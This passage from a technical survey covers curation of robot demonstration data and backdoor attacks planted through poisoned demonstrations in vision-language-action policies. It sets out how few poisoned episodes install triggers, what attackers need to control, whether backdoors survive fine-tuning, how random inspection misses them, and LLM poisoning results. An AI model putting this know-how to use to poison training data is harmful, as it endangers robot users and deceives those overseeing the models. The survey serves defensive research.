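| Flagged episodes relabelled | 72 of 80 | 90.0% (82 to 95) | 65% |

The four extra successes after removal could easily be due to chance. The gain from relabelling is more convincing, although its interval still touches the one for the uncorrected data. Relabelling may be better for a small dataset because it keeps sound movements that were mislabelled. With 30% of the labels wrong, even a perfect filter would discard about 380 such demonstrations, and a policy needs many examples of a difficult movement such as placing a mug.

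The choice between MMPF and a simpler method mattered less here. Relabelling with MMPF gave 72 successes, and relabelling with confident learning gave 68. On the bottle and mug dataset, relabelling with MMPF raised the success rate from 62.5% to 77.5%, while relabelling with confident learning gave 60%. Each rate comes from only 40 runs.

MMPF can only suggest instructions from a fixed list of tasks. If a RoboCrowd visitor spent an episode playing with the robot, every label on the list would be wrong, and removing the episode would be better than relabeling it. MMPF also needs several episodes for each task, so it does not suit a dataset in which hundreds of hobbyists each word their instructions in their own way. Holk and colleagues leave free-form instructions and naturally occurring errors to future work.

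A vision-language model can write new instructions without such a list. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes giving a model sample frames and the original instruction, and asking for a new instruction of random length. This raised the number of distinct instructions from 71,121 to 146,485. One of the source datasets had only 104 distinct instructions for 39,350 episodes, so more variety was probably useful. But a count of distinct instructions does not show how many are correct.

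*Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) describes using a vision-language model to split each demonstration into shorter ones, each with its own instruction. On LIBERO, the extra data helped two policies follow instructions and carry out tasks they had not trained on. Splitting could also recover the useful first half of a recording like the Tootsie Roll episode in RoboCrowd, where the rest was play.

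Relabelling makes sense when the movement is sound and only the instruction is wrong. If the video is corrupted or the joint readings don't match the movement, the episode has to be repaired from the raw recording or removed.

### Scores based on the recordings alone

Some demonstrations have the right instruction but are still poor examples to copy. Curation methods try to find them by scoring each episode and discarding the lowest-scoring ones. The simplest scores describe how the robot moves. For example, *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a score based on power spectral density, which separates slow motion from rapid jitter.

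*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven simple scores in a small simulator where a gripper carries an object to a goal. Bedi damaged 40% of the demonstrations, then checked whether each score could detect the damaged ones and whether filtering by that score produced a better policy.

A standard outlier detector found shaking, detours and recordings that ended early almost perfectly, but it did no better than guessing when the gripper dropped the object on the way. A smoothness score tended to rank demonstrations with dropped objects above good ones, because opening the gripper too early does not make the arm shake. The table shows success rates for policies trained on the data with dropped objects.

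| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only undamaged demonstrations | 62.7% |
| Filtered by comparing each path with similar ones | 48.0% |
| Filtered by agreement with the typical path | 37.3% |
| Unfiltered | 36.0% |
| Filtered by smoothness | 27.3% |

Both scores based on the arm's path detected dropped objects fairly well, but only one clearly improved the policy. A filter also discards good demonstrations by mistake, so its usefulness depends on more than its detection rate.

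Bedi used one simple task and three training runs, and the harm from the smoothness filter was no larger than the variation between runs. Bedi also chose the defects partly to expose the weakness of scores based on actions. A task check like the one in AXIS should have caught the dropped objects, because they never reached the goal, so it makes sense to run the simple rules before any of these scores.

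Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, look for demonstrations in which the situation predicts the action. They use the mutual information between states $S$ and actions $A$:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

$H(A)$ measures how varied the actions are overall, and $H(A\mid S)$ measures how uncertain the action remains once the state is known. Suppose a cup is on the left in half of the episodes and on the right in the others. If the operator always reaches for the cup, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the operator picks a side at random, it is 0 bits, because the cup's position does not predict the movement. It is also 0 bits if the operator always reaches left, because the action never varies.

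Hejna and colleagues estimate how much each step adds to the mutual information of the whole dataset, by comparing it with the most similar steps. An episode's score is the average over its $T$ steps:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat I(s_t,a_t)$$

They do not filter individual steps, because the exact moment when a gripper closes is hard to predict. Removing the least predictable steps could delete the grasp from every episode.

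On a simulated task of moving a can, filtering improved success by more than 10% compared with training on all the data. Results on a real arm were mixed. For putting a pen in a cup, the best-scoring half of the demonstrations worked much better than a random half, but the full dataset worked slightly better still. Operators deliberately made mistakes in half of those demonstrations, so keeping poor data can work better than discarding it. Each real-arm result comes from only 15 trials.

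A long pause may also raise an episode's score, as Hejna and colleagues warn, because a robot that stands still is very predictable. Filtering by this score might therefore keep the kind of idle data that made OpenVLA freeze.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, target slow and unproductive stretches directly. They train a model to look at two images from a demonstration and estimate how much time passed between them. The score for a stretch of $T$ seconds is

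$$V=T-T_p$$

where $T_p$ is the model's estimate. If two seconds of recording contain only as much visible progress as half a second usually would, $V$ is 1.5. The software spreads these values over the individual steps, combines each with the average for its episode, and removes steps above a threshold. A separate filter removes stretches whose images and actions are nearly identical to others in the dataset.

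| Dataset | Data removed | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic (simulated, operators of different skill) | 29.6% | 5.4 points |
| Open X-Embodiment (tested in simulation) | 15.8% | 8.1 points |
| Sirius-Fleet (real robot, policy runs with human corrections) | 7.9% | 32.9 points |

The first two gains may be slightly inflated, because Zhang and colleagues chose their thresholds based on policy performance on those two datasets. They did not tune the thresholds on Sirius-Fleet, where the gain was largest. But a rise from about 47% to 80% after removing 8% of the data is surprisingly large, and it would be good for another team to replicate it.

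Zhang and colleagues inspected a sample of the flagged stretches and found that most contained slow motion, pauses, failed grasps or dropped objects. The method assumes that a task advances steadily, so it may wrongly flag stirring or waiting for food to cook. It also assumes that most of the data is good, since the model learns what normal progress looks like from the same recordings.

### Scores based on the effect on a policy

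A demonstration can be smooth, predictable and fast but still teach a policy the wrong thing. The most direct way to measure its value is to train one policy with it and one without, then compare their performance. Doing this for every episode in a large pool would take far too long, so researchers estimate the difference.

Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, use datamodels, which predict a policy's performance from the list of episodes it trained on. Their datamodel gives each episode $z_i$ a value $\tau(z_i)$ and adds up the values of the episodes in a selection $D'$:

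$$\hat f(D')=\sum_{z_i\in D'}\tau(z_i)$$

One way to find these values is to train many policies on random selections of episodes and see which episodes go with better results. Suppose a policy trained on episodes A and B scores 60, one trained on A and C scores 40, and one trained on B and C scores 50. The values that add up to these scores are 25 for A, 35 for B and 15 for C, so B is the most useful. With real data the sums don't fit exactly, so the software finds the values with the smallest squared error.

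For large policies, Dass and colleagues reduce computation by training on all the data and calculating how the result would change if each episode counted slightly more or less. They measure how closely a policy predicts the actions in a few demonstrations of the target task, which avoids testing every policy on a robot. In one simulated task, selecting data by this measure worked almost as well as selecting it by actual success.

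Across 50 simulated tasks, the method's selections improved on the best earlier method by 10%. The method also picked useful episodes from Open X-Embodiment for a Tiago robot, although none of the recordings it chose from came from that robot.

The highest- and lowest-ranked examples often looked alike and came from the same dataset. Dass and colleagues suggest that the difference is in the actions, since similar scenes can go with very different movements. A person would therefore struggle to predict from the images which episodes help. The main drawback is that estimating the values takes several times as much computing as training a policy on all the data.

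Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, go further and use the results of actual robot runs. They rely on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a demonstration $\xi$, the score is

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

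Here $\tau$ is a run of the policy, $H$ is its number of steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The term $\Psi_a$ estimates how much the demonstrated step $(s,a)$ encouraged the policy to choose action $a'$ in state $s'$. A demonstration scores well if it encouraged the actions in successful runs and badly if it encouraged those in failed ones. If its average effect was 1 unit in each of eight successful runs and 3 units in each of two failed runs, its score would be $(8-6)/10=0.2$.

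One experiment shows why the outcome of a run can matter more than the quality of the motion. The robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations it slid the bin, and in the rest it picked the bin up first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. Policies trained on data filtered or selected with influence scores succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

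The mutual information score did not help in this experiment. The demonstrations in which the operator picked up the bin varied more, so they received lower scores, and the policy kept sliding the bin. In a similar test, a robot had learned to choose its movement partly from the background colour, and using influence scores raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. Each of these policies had 25 trials.

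Removing data does not always improve a policy. On one simulated task, Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while on an easier task about 15% of the data was enough. Their method needs 25 to 100 runs of the policy, and somebody has to judge whether each run succeeded. Calculating the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy.

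Several 2026 methods try to reduce these requirements. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) and *RoboDrop* (2026) compare demonstrations by their gradients, the directions in which each would push the policy's parameters during training. They score a demonstration as useful if its gradient points in the same direction as those of the target task's demonstrations. *ATHENA* (2026) presents a faster form of influence functions for several tasks at once.

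Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, avoid the training altogether. They run an existing policy on the demonstrations and record its errors, meaning the differences between what it predicts and what the operator did. Their score for a candidate step compared with a step $j$ from the target task is

$$U=\hat\kappa(s_j,s)\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos(e_{j,b},e_b)$$

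The factor $\hat\kappa$ measures how similar the two situations look to the policy, and the cosine measures whether the policy's errors $e$ point in the same direction. The average covers $B=4$ draws of the random noise from which these policies generate actions. If the policy reaches too far left in the target task, a useful candidate comes from a similar situation where the policy also reaches too far left.

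Jeong and colleagues compared this method with six others on ten LIBERO tasks. They had a few demonstrations of each task and selected another 450 from a pool of 4,500 demonstrations of other tasks. Three of the six methods select demonstrations resembling those of the target task, and they reached 27.2% to 30.5% with Octo and 28.4% to 32.8% with SmolVLA. The table shows results for the other three, which estimate a demonstration's effect on the policy. Its curation times are for Octo on one graphics card.

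| How they chose the extra demonstrations | Curation time per task | Success with Octo | Success with SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra demonstrations | None | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| All 4,500 | None | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| At random | None | 30.9% | 27.9% |
| *Quality over Quantity* | 13 minutes | 29.8% | 27.6% |
| Datamodels, from Dass and colleagues | 505 minutes | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| *RoboDrop* | 21 minutes | 33.4% | 31.3% |
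| Agreement of errors, from Jeong and colleagues | 2 minutes | 35.3% | 32.9% |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, especially for SmolVLA. With Octo, selecting data with datamodels took eight hours of computation and did no better than random selection. On the much larger RoboCasa365 benchmark, every method scored between 17.6% and 19.8%, with random selection at 18.6%.

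Jeong and colleagues had to adapt the other methods to their own test, and each method had to make one selection for all ten tasks. Datamodels may well do better when they select data for a single task. Still, the results are a good reason to compare any curation method with a random selection of the same size.

### What a high score can hide

These scores rank episodes by how much they should help with chosen tasks, and an episode with the wrong instruction can still help. In Holk and colleagues' test on ordinary LIBERO-Object, leaving in the wrong labels did no measurable harm, so a score based on success in that test would be unlikely to rank the mislabeled episodes lower. The harm appeared only when the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene.

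None of the formulas takes licences into account, so an episode from the non-commercial part of RH20T could rank first for a commercial robot even though the licence forbids that use. The developer should check licences before calculating any scores, because datamodels and influence functions require training a policy on the candidate episodes, which a non-commercial licence may not allow.

Unsafe demonstrations can also rank highly. In Agia and colleagues' formula, a successful run counts as 1 even if the robot knocks over a glass. Such a run would therefore raise the score of a demonstration that encouraged this behaviour. The developer could set $R$ to −1 for any run with a collision, which would require safety labels for the 25 to 100 test runs but not for every demonstration.

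A progress score may penalise caution. An operator who slows down near a colleague's hand makes less visible progress per second, so Zhang and colleagues' method might remove those steps. An auditor could prevent this by keeping any stretch in which a person is close to the robot, if the recording shows where the person is.

An attacker could also supply demonstrations that improve a policy's ordinary performance while planting a backdoor in it, so a high score is no evidence that a contributor is honest.

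## Backdoors planted through contributed demonstrations

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a policy during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a word in the instruction or an object on the table. Without the trigger the robot does its normal task, so ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor. Researchers have planted one in a small robot policy with three poisoned episodes among 320 clean ones. It is much less clear whether an outside contributor could do the same to a pool of tens of thousands of episodes. Several published attacks also assume that the attacker controls the training, which a contributor does not.

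### How a policy learns two behaviours

The attacker supplies episodes in which the trigger appears with an unwanted behaviour. Training treats every recorded action as correct, so the policy learns this behaviour the same way it learns to pick up a cup. The poisoning rate is the share of training episodes the attacker supplied or altered.

Two datasets with opposite gripper codings can push a policy into a compromise, which people may notice when the robot fails. A trigger avoids this conflict because it marks the episodes in which the policy should act differently. Let $a$ be the right action in some situation, $b$ the action the attacker wants and $\rho$ the poisoning rate. If the policy predicts $g_0$ without the trigger and $g_1$ with it, the average squared loss is

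$$L=(1-\rho)(g_0-a)^2+\rho(g_1-b)^2$$

The loss is smallest at $g_0=a$ and $g_1=b$ for any $\rho$ between 0 and 1. A policy that fitted its data perfectly would therefore perform its normal task and respond to the trigger, even if the poisoning rate were tiny.

Real policies don't fit their data perfectly, so they need enough poisoned examples to connect the trigger with the behaviour. They also use the same parameters to predict actions with and without the trigger, so training on clean episodes can undo part of what the poisoned ones taught. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this interference in OpenVLA-OFT. Under ordinary mixed training, the updates from clean and poisoned data opposed each other in 68% of comparisons.

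The planted behaviour can be crude or elaborate. *TMT* (2026) illustrates three backdoors on a simulated task of putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. When the trigger is present, BadVLA makes the robot move away from the objects, and DropVLA makes the gripper open in the middle of the task. GoBA makes the robot pick up and carry a different object, a "toxic box", which requires it to perform several steps correctly.

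### What the attacker has to control

A contributor to a public pool decides what is in their own episodes. They have no say over which model other people train, how long they train it or what other data they add. Four attacks roughly fit this position:

- Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, used a trigger word to disable a SmolVLA policy.
- Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, used everyday workshop objects as triggers for two industrial arms.
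- Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, presented GoBA, which relies on physical objects in the training data.
- Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, presented BackdoorVLA, which combines a word with an object.

*BadVLA* (2025) assumes a much more powerful attacker, who can also change the loss function and the training procedure, as an outside firm hired to train a model could. Huang and colleagues' attack requires the same access. Both attacks are a concern for anyone who buys or downloads a finished policy, but they are poor evidence of what a contributor could do. The papers' own categories can make this difference hard to see. For example, *AttackVLA* describes BadVLA as data poisoning, although BadVLA also changes the training procedure, training different parts of the model in two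 stages.

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's starting position as the trigger. As in the four attacks above, the attacker needs access only to the training data to plant the backdoor. But to activate it, someone has to put the victim's arm into the right position. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician who resets the joints as part of the job, which an anonymous uploader could not do.

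| Attack | What the attacker controls in training | What activates it | Open to a pool contributor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, Bühler and Schutera | Some episodes | A word in the instruction | Yes |
| Industrial arms, Zhang and colleagues | Some episodes | An object in view | Yes |
| GoBA, Zhou and colleagues | Some episodes | An object in view | Yes |
| BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues | Some episodes | A word and an object | Yes |
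| State Backdoor, Guo and colleagues | Some episodes | The arm's starting position | Planting only; activation needs access to the robot |
| *BadVLA* | The training process | A patch in the image or an object in view | No |
| 1% attack, Huang and colleagues | Some episodes and the training process | An object in view | No |

"Yes" in the last column refers to planting the backdoor. To trigger it, a contributor who never meets the victim would still need somebody to type the word or place the object. A common word or object could also turn up by chance, and the robot would then misbehave at a moment nobody had chosen.

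### Three poisoned episodes among 320

The SmolVLA study, from July 2026, comes closest to the situation of a hobbyist who trains on other people's recordings. Bühler and Schutera recorded 400 episodes of an SO-101 arm picking up a blue Lego brick and placing it on a black square, and set aside 80 for testing. They trained SmolVLA on the other 320 for 100,000 steps. They then trained three versions of this model for another 40,000 steps, adding zero, one or three poisoned episodes. The poisoned episodes paired the trigger word with a fixed arm position unrelated to the brick.

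Each of the three policies had 30 trials with normal instructions and 90 with the trigger word. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Poisoned episodes added | Success with normal instructions | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% (25 of 90) |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% (6 of 90) |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% (0 of 90) |

After training with three poisoned episodes, the robot went to the planted position and stayed there whenever the instruction contained the trigger word. The trigger worked anywhere in the sentence, although the poisoned episodes had it in only one place. The robot's success rate with normal instructions did not change, so a user who tested only those would not have noticed the backdoor.

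With one poisoned episode, by contrast, the policy's predictions on the 80 test episodes stayed about as accurate as before, even when the instruction contained the trigger word. The robot still moved roughly as it should but usually failed to finish the task. The policy had apparently not learned the planted position.

The main weakness is in the first row of the table, where the trigger word alone lowered the unpoisoned policy's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%, presumably because SmolVLA had never trained on an instruction like that. The fair measure of one poisoned episode's effect is therefore the drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, which is about half the drop from 50%. The difference between 25 successes and 6 is too large to attribute to chance in the trials, but Bühler and Schutera trained each version only once, so normal variation between training runs could account for some of it.

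The experiments also used only one trigger word. Testing the poisoned policies with another unfamiliar word would have shown whether they responded to the trigger itself or had become more sensitive to odd instructions in general. This objection matters less for the policy trained with three poisoned episodes, because general sensitivity would not explain why the robot went to the planted position.

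The setting probably favoured the attack. All the clean episodes show the same task, so a model can easily pick out a word that never occurs in them, whereas a public pool has many rare words, typing errors and languages. The clean success rate is also low, at about 50%. Bühler and Schutera attribute this to the 30-second time limit, the random position of the brick, limited computing power and movement in the cameras and motors. They present the study, which used one task, one model and one robot, as proof that the attack is possible.

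### Five poisoned episodes on industrial arms

Zhang and colleagues presented their study at a robotics workshop in September 2026. They used two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate and an xArm 6, to sort screws by colour and pack parts. They poisoned five episodes, a rate of 10%, so the policies must have learned from only about 50 demonstrations.

Each condition had ten trials. The poisoned policies completed the normal task in 8 to 10 trials without the trigger and produced the planted failure in 8 to 10 trials with a trigger object in view. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 49% and 94%, so the observed differences between robots and tasks are weak evidence of real ones.

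The paper describes the planted failure inconsistently. The text says the robots put objects in the wrong place, but the illustrated runs show them dropping a screw or a roll of solder wire while lifting it. Robots also drop things by accident, so it would help to know how often a policy trained on clean data dropped objects with the same trigger objects in view. The published results don't include that comparison.

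One episode in ten is a lot to poison for anyone who does not run the data collection, though Zhang and colleagues call that share "minute". In SmolVLA's pool of 22,900 episodes, an attacker would have to poison 2,290. But if a factory buys 50 demonstrations from a contractor, a single dishonest operator could easily supply the five needed.

### Disrupting a task and taking it over

Making a robot complete a different task is much harder for an attacker than making it fail, since almost any wrong movement will cause a failure. To complete a different task, the robot has to approach the right object, grasp it, carry it and put it down, correcting its path along the way.

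GoBA and BackdoorVLA both aim for this kind of control. Failure First's *GoBA*, an online summary of the paper, gives GoBA's success rate as 97%. For BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues report that at a poisoning rate of 4%, the robot carried out the attacker's task in an average of 58.4% of simulated runs (75% for OpenVLA, 52% for SpatialVLA and 48% for π0-fast, a variant of π0). On a real Franka arm, the attack succeeded in 50% of triggered runs, and the robot did its normal task in 60% of clean runs.

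The attack's average success rate on OpenVLA rose from 61% to 75% when the poisoning rate went from 2% to 4%, but only to 76% at a poisoning rate of 10%. A word alone worked better as a trigger than a word and an object together (67% against 58%), and an object alone worked worst (46%).

Li and colleagues also found that as training continued, the backdoor first grew stronger and then weakened. They chose how long to train each model by balancing the attack's success against the resources training required. A contributor can't choose the length of training, so the published success rates are probably somewhat higher than a real contributor could expect.

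In November 2026, Huang and colleagues tested GoBA, BackdoorVLA and their own attack with only 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, or five out of about 500 for each group of ten LIBERO tasks. The ranges below cover the averages for four models.

| Attack at 1% poisoning | Robot completes the attacker's task | Robot fails its own task |
|---|---|---|
| None, but trigger object in view | 0% | 6% to 32% |
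| GoBA | 8% to 17% | 73% to 94% |
| BackdoorVLA | 11% to 18% | 70% to 94% |
| Huang and colleagues' own attack | 75% to 80% | 89% to 99% |

The attacks in the middle two rows matter most for public pools because they need no control over training. Five poisoned demonstrations usually stopped the robot from completing its assigned task, but rarely made it complete the attacker's. On one group of tasks, a few examples were enough to make the robots move towards the trigger object nearly every time, but GoBA's robots then failed in about half of their runs between lifting the object and releasing it.

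Huang and colleagues adapted the competing attacks themselves and had an interest in beating them, so the rates of completed takeovers reported for those attacks may be too low. The comparison of normal performance is even less reliable because the policies had different starting points. Huang and colleagues' own version started from a policy that had already trained on clean LIBERO data for 150,000 steps, while the policies for the two older attacks started from OpenVLA's general weights. Those two attacks appeared to reduce OpenVLA-OFT's clean success rate to about 81%, from a published 97%.

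Huang and colleagues tested their attack on a real robot arm, using two poisoned and 200 clean demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger present, the robot completed the planted task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its own task in 72. It also failed its own task in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger, so a count of failures caused by the attack has to exclude those that would have happened anyway.

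In State Backdoor, Guo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data for five tasks on an SO-101 arm. In the triggered position, the robot failed in 90% to 98% of trials, while clean policies failed in up to about 20%. But on LIBERO's longest tasks, the trigger seems to have had no effect on a policy called ACT. The paper's table gives the attack a 45.7% success rate there, but ACT without a backdoor succeeded in only 52.3% of runs, so it already failed in 47.7%.

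### Why BadVLA's data-only test failed

*BadVLA* includes a result that seems to contradict these attacks. As a baseline, it tested poisoning only the data, by adding a visual trigger to some training examples, pairing it with a random action and training OpenVLA in the usual way. The reported attack success rate was 0% for all three triggers on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. With the paper's full method, task success rates were 93% to 100% without the trigger and 5% or less with it.

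The zero does not mean that the robot resisted the attack. *BadVLA* calculates attack success as

$$\text{ASR}=\min\left(1,\left(1-\frac{S_1}{\hat S_1}\right)\frac{S_0}{\hat S_0}\right)$$

where $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the poisoned policy's success rates with and without the trigger, and $\hat S_1$ and $\hat S_0$ are those of a clean policy. The data-only version succeeded in 0% of runs without the trigger, so $S_0=0$ and the whole expression is zero. The robot could no longer do anything, triggered or not. That is a failed attack, because any user would notice it, but the training had broken the policy completely.

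Random actions explain part of this. In the loss function above, the policy can learn $g_1=b$ only if $b$ is predictable. If $b$ changes at random from one example to the next, the best prediction is its average, which leaves large errors that training cannot reduce. The attacks that worked trained the policy on a consistent target, such as a fixed position or a complete alternative task.

Guo and colleagues compared random and consistent target movements on SmolVLA. With random movements, the attack succeeded in 68% to 76% of trials and the policy did its normal task in 69% to 79%. With consistent movements, both figures were around 90%. Randomness therefore weakened the backdoor and reduced normal performance, but the attack still succeeded in most trials.

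Something else must have contributed to the collapse in *BadVLA*. A very high poisoning rate could have caused it, but the paper does not report the rate for this test. Unsuitable training settings are another possibility, since a second comparison method in the same table, which changes the loss function, also scored zero everywhere. Either way, the result is weak evidence that an attacker needs control over training.

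### From small experiments to a public pool

Bühler and Schutera estimated how much poisoned data a real attack on the pool used to train SmolVLA would need. Three poisoned episodes made up about 1% of their own training data. The same share of the pool's 22,900 episodes is about 230, which at 15 seconds each is less than an hour of recordings.

A single contributor could supply 230 episodes without standing out. The average dataset in SmolVLA's selection has about 48 episodes, so 230 would fill about five datasets. One contributor already supplies 57 of the 791 datasets in version 3 of the LeRobot community pool, so a pool builder would not find five uploads from one account unusual. There is no reason to suspect that contributor of anything.

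The estimate of 230 poisoned episodes assumes that a backdoor requires a fixed share of the pool to be poisoned. If it requires a fixed number of episodes instead, three might be enough for a pool of any size. Three episodes would make up 0.013% of SmolVLA's data.

For language models, the number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked on every model when they used 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed when they used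 only 100.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Adding clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples the backdoor needed. This agrees with the loss function above, where the best solution does not depend on $\rho$. The model needs to train on a certain number of examples with the trigger, and clean data without the trigger may interfere only slightly with what it learns from them.

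The robot experiments are loosely consistent with this. Five poisoned episodes in about 50 were enough to disrupt tasks on the industrial arms, three in 323 disabled SmolVLA, and five in about 500 usually disrupted the LIBERO policies. The largest dataset was about ten times the size of the smallest, yet the number of poisoned episodes hardly changed. But the three studies used different robots, models and triggers, and nobody tested whether fewer episodes would have worked on the industrial arms. SmolVLA's pool is about 46 times as large as the largest of these datasets.

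Adding clean episodes while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed would show how a larger pool affects a backdoor, but none of the robot studies did this. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, but the number of poisoned episodes changed with it. Bühler and Schutera describe the effect of a larger pool as an open question.

Several differences between text and robot data could move the number up or down:

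- **Examples per episode.** At 30 steps per second, a 15-second episode contains 450 training examples, so three episodes supply 1,350. Consecutive steps are nearly identical, however, so they probably teach much less than 1,350 separate documents would.
- **Repetition.** Training on a small dataset goes through it many times. With 64 examples per training step, for example, 40,000 steps would cover Bühler and Schutera's data about 18 times. A large pool usually gets fewer passes, which gives the policy less practice with each poisoned episode.
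- **Variety.** A backdoor taught on one arm may not work on another with different cameras and joints. The LeRobot pool offers little protection here, because most of its datasets come from two closely related arms.
- **Processing.** The machine rewriting of SmolVLA's instructions may well have removed any strange words, so the projection to 22,900 episodes probably overstates the danger from a trigger word in that particular pool. It would not have affected an object in the images.

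Duplicate copies in a pool would also make the policy train on a poisoned episode more often, and they would remain available after the publisher deleted the original.

### Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning

A backdoor in a shared pool would usually have to survive another round of training, because most users fine-tune a pre-trained policy on demonstrations from their own robot. These demonstrations would normally be clean. Fine-tuning on them might overwrite the backdoor, or might leave it intact, since clean demonstrations never contain the trigger and so never correct the policy's response to it.

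The most direct evidence on robots comes from attacks in which the attacker controls training. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor mostly survived fine-tuning on a different group of LIBERO tasks, with attack success rates between 71% and 100%. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports much lower success rates for the same attack after clean fine-tuning: 31.7% on LIBERO, 39.4% in a second simulator and 36.6% on real robots.

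The two papers can both be right, because the result depends on which parts of the model the later training changes. BadVLA's backdoor is in the part that processes images. It has a good chance of surviving if fine-tuning leaves that part mostly untouched, but training that changes the whole model could weaken it. *Inject Once Survive Later* also presents a new attack designed to persist, so its case is stronger if the older attack fades. The new attack still succeeded in 95.3% of LIBERO runs and 79.8% of real-world runs after clean fine-tuning. However, the attacker has to publish the pre-trained model, so the risk comes from downloading policies from strangers, even for a user who trusts all the data.

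Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one of their backdoored policies on clean data from the same tasks. Before fine-tuning, the policy completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of runs. This fell to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Normal performance also fell slightly, so some of the decline may be due to the policy getting worse overall.

Of the attacks open to a contributor, only the one in the industrial-arm study has been tested in a comparable way. The planted failure still appeared in three or four of five triggered trials after fine-tuning on additional clean data. Five trials is a very small sample, and the robot, cameras and task all stayed the same. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training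 data, and they could not explain why.

None of these tests covers the case that would matter most for a public pool. A researcher would have to put a few poisoned episodes into a large pool, pre-train a policy on it, let a user fine-tune that policy for a different robot and task, and only then present the trigger. SmolVLA is small enough that a university laboratory could afford to do this. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, the poisoned episodes entered during the last round of training, so it did not test whether the backdoor would persist through further training.

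### Cases outside the laboratory

None of these papers reports a public robot dataset that someone had poisoned maliciously. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists seven training-time attacks on VLAs, all of which researchers built to study the danger. The lack of reported cases is only weakly reassuring, because a working backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and none of the dataset audits described in earlier sections looked for one.

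Attackers also have less motive today than they may have later. Most policies trained on community data run on hobbyists' robots, and an attacker would gain little from making a Lego-sorting arm freeze. The motive would grow if companies trained warehouse and home robots on the same data pools, which could still contain recordings uploaded now.

Poisoned episodes can also become public without malice. Bühler and Schutera link to their datasets from their code page so that others can repeat the experiment. If those datasets include the poisoned versions, a program that collects every SO-101 dataset it can find could add them to a new pool unless its operator reads the descriptions.

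Dataset owners might even plant backdoors in their own data. Guo and colleagues propose using State Backdoor as a watermark. The owner marks some of the episodes and can later identify a policy trained on them by how it behaves when the arm starts in a secret position. In their tests, the owner could pick out the right position from a list of candidates 97.3% of the time on average. This could help to prove that a company had trained on data without permission, but robots trained legitimately on the dataset would have the hidden behaviour too.

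## Detecting and removing backdoors

A defender can search the demonstrations before training, repair the trained policy, or monitor the robot while it works. Monitoring has produced the best results so far, mostly against triggers that appear in the camera image. Removing a poisoned episode takes the least work before training, but there is hardly any evidence on how to find one.

| Defence | When it acts | Tested against backdoors on a real robot? |
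|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a random sample of episodes | Before training | No |
| Searching automatically for unusual episodes | Before training | No |
| Limiting each contributor's share | Before training | No |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | After training | Yes |
| Pruning parts of the network | After training | Yes |
| Searching for the trigger | After training | Yes |
| Teaching the policy to ignore a known trigger | After training | Only in simulation |
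| Training with a contributor left out | After training | No |
| Removing bad demonstrations and retraining | After training | Only with faulty demonstrations that had no trigger |
| Erasing suspicious parts of the camera image | During operation | Yes |
| Raising an alarm when the policy's internal activity is unusual | During operation | Yes |

### Inspecting a random sample

Suppose a dataset has $N$ episodes, $K$ of them poisoned, and a reviewer checks $n$ at random. The probability of finding at least one poisoned episode is

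$$P=1-\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Bühler and Schutera disabled SmolVLA with three poisoned episodes in a set of 323. A reviewer who checks 32 of the 323 episodes at random has only about a 27% chance of finding at least one poisoned episode, because the chance of missing all three is 291/323 × 290/322 × 289/321, or about 73%.

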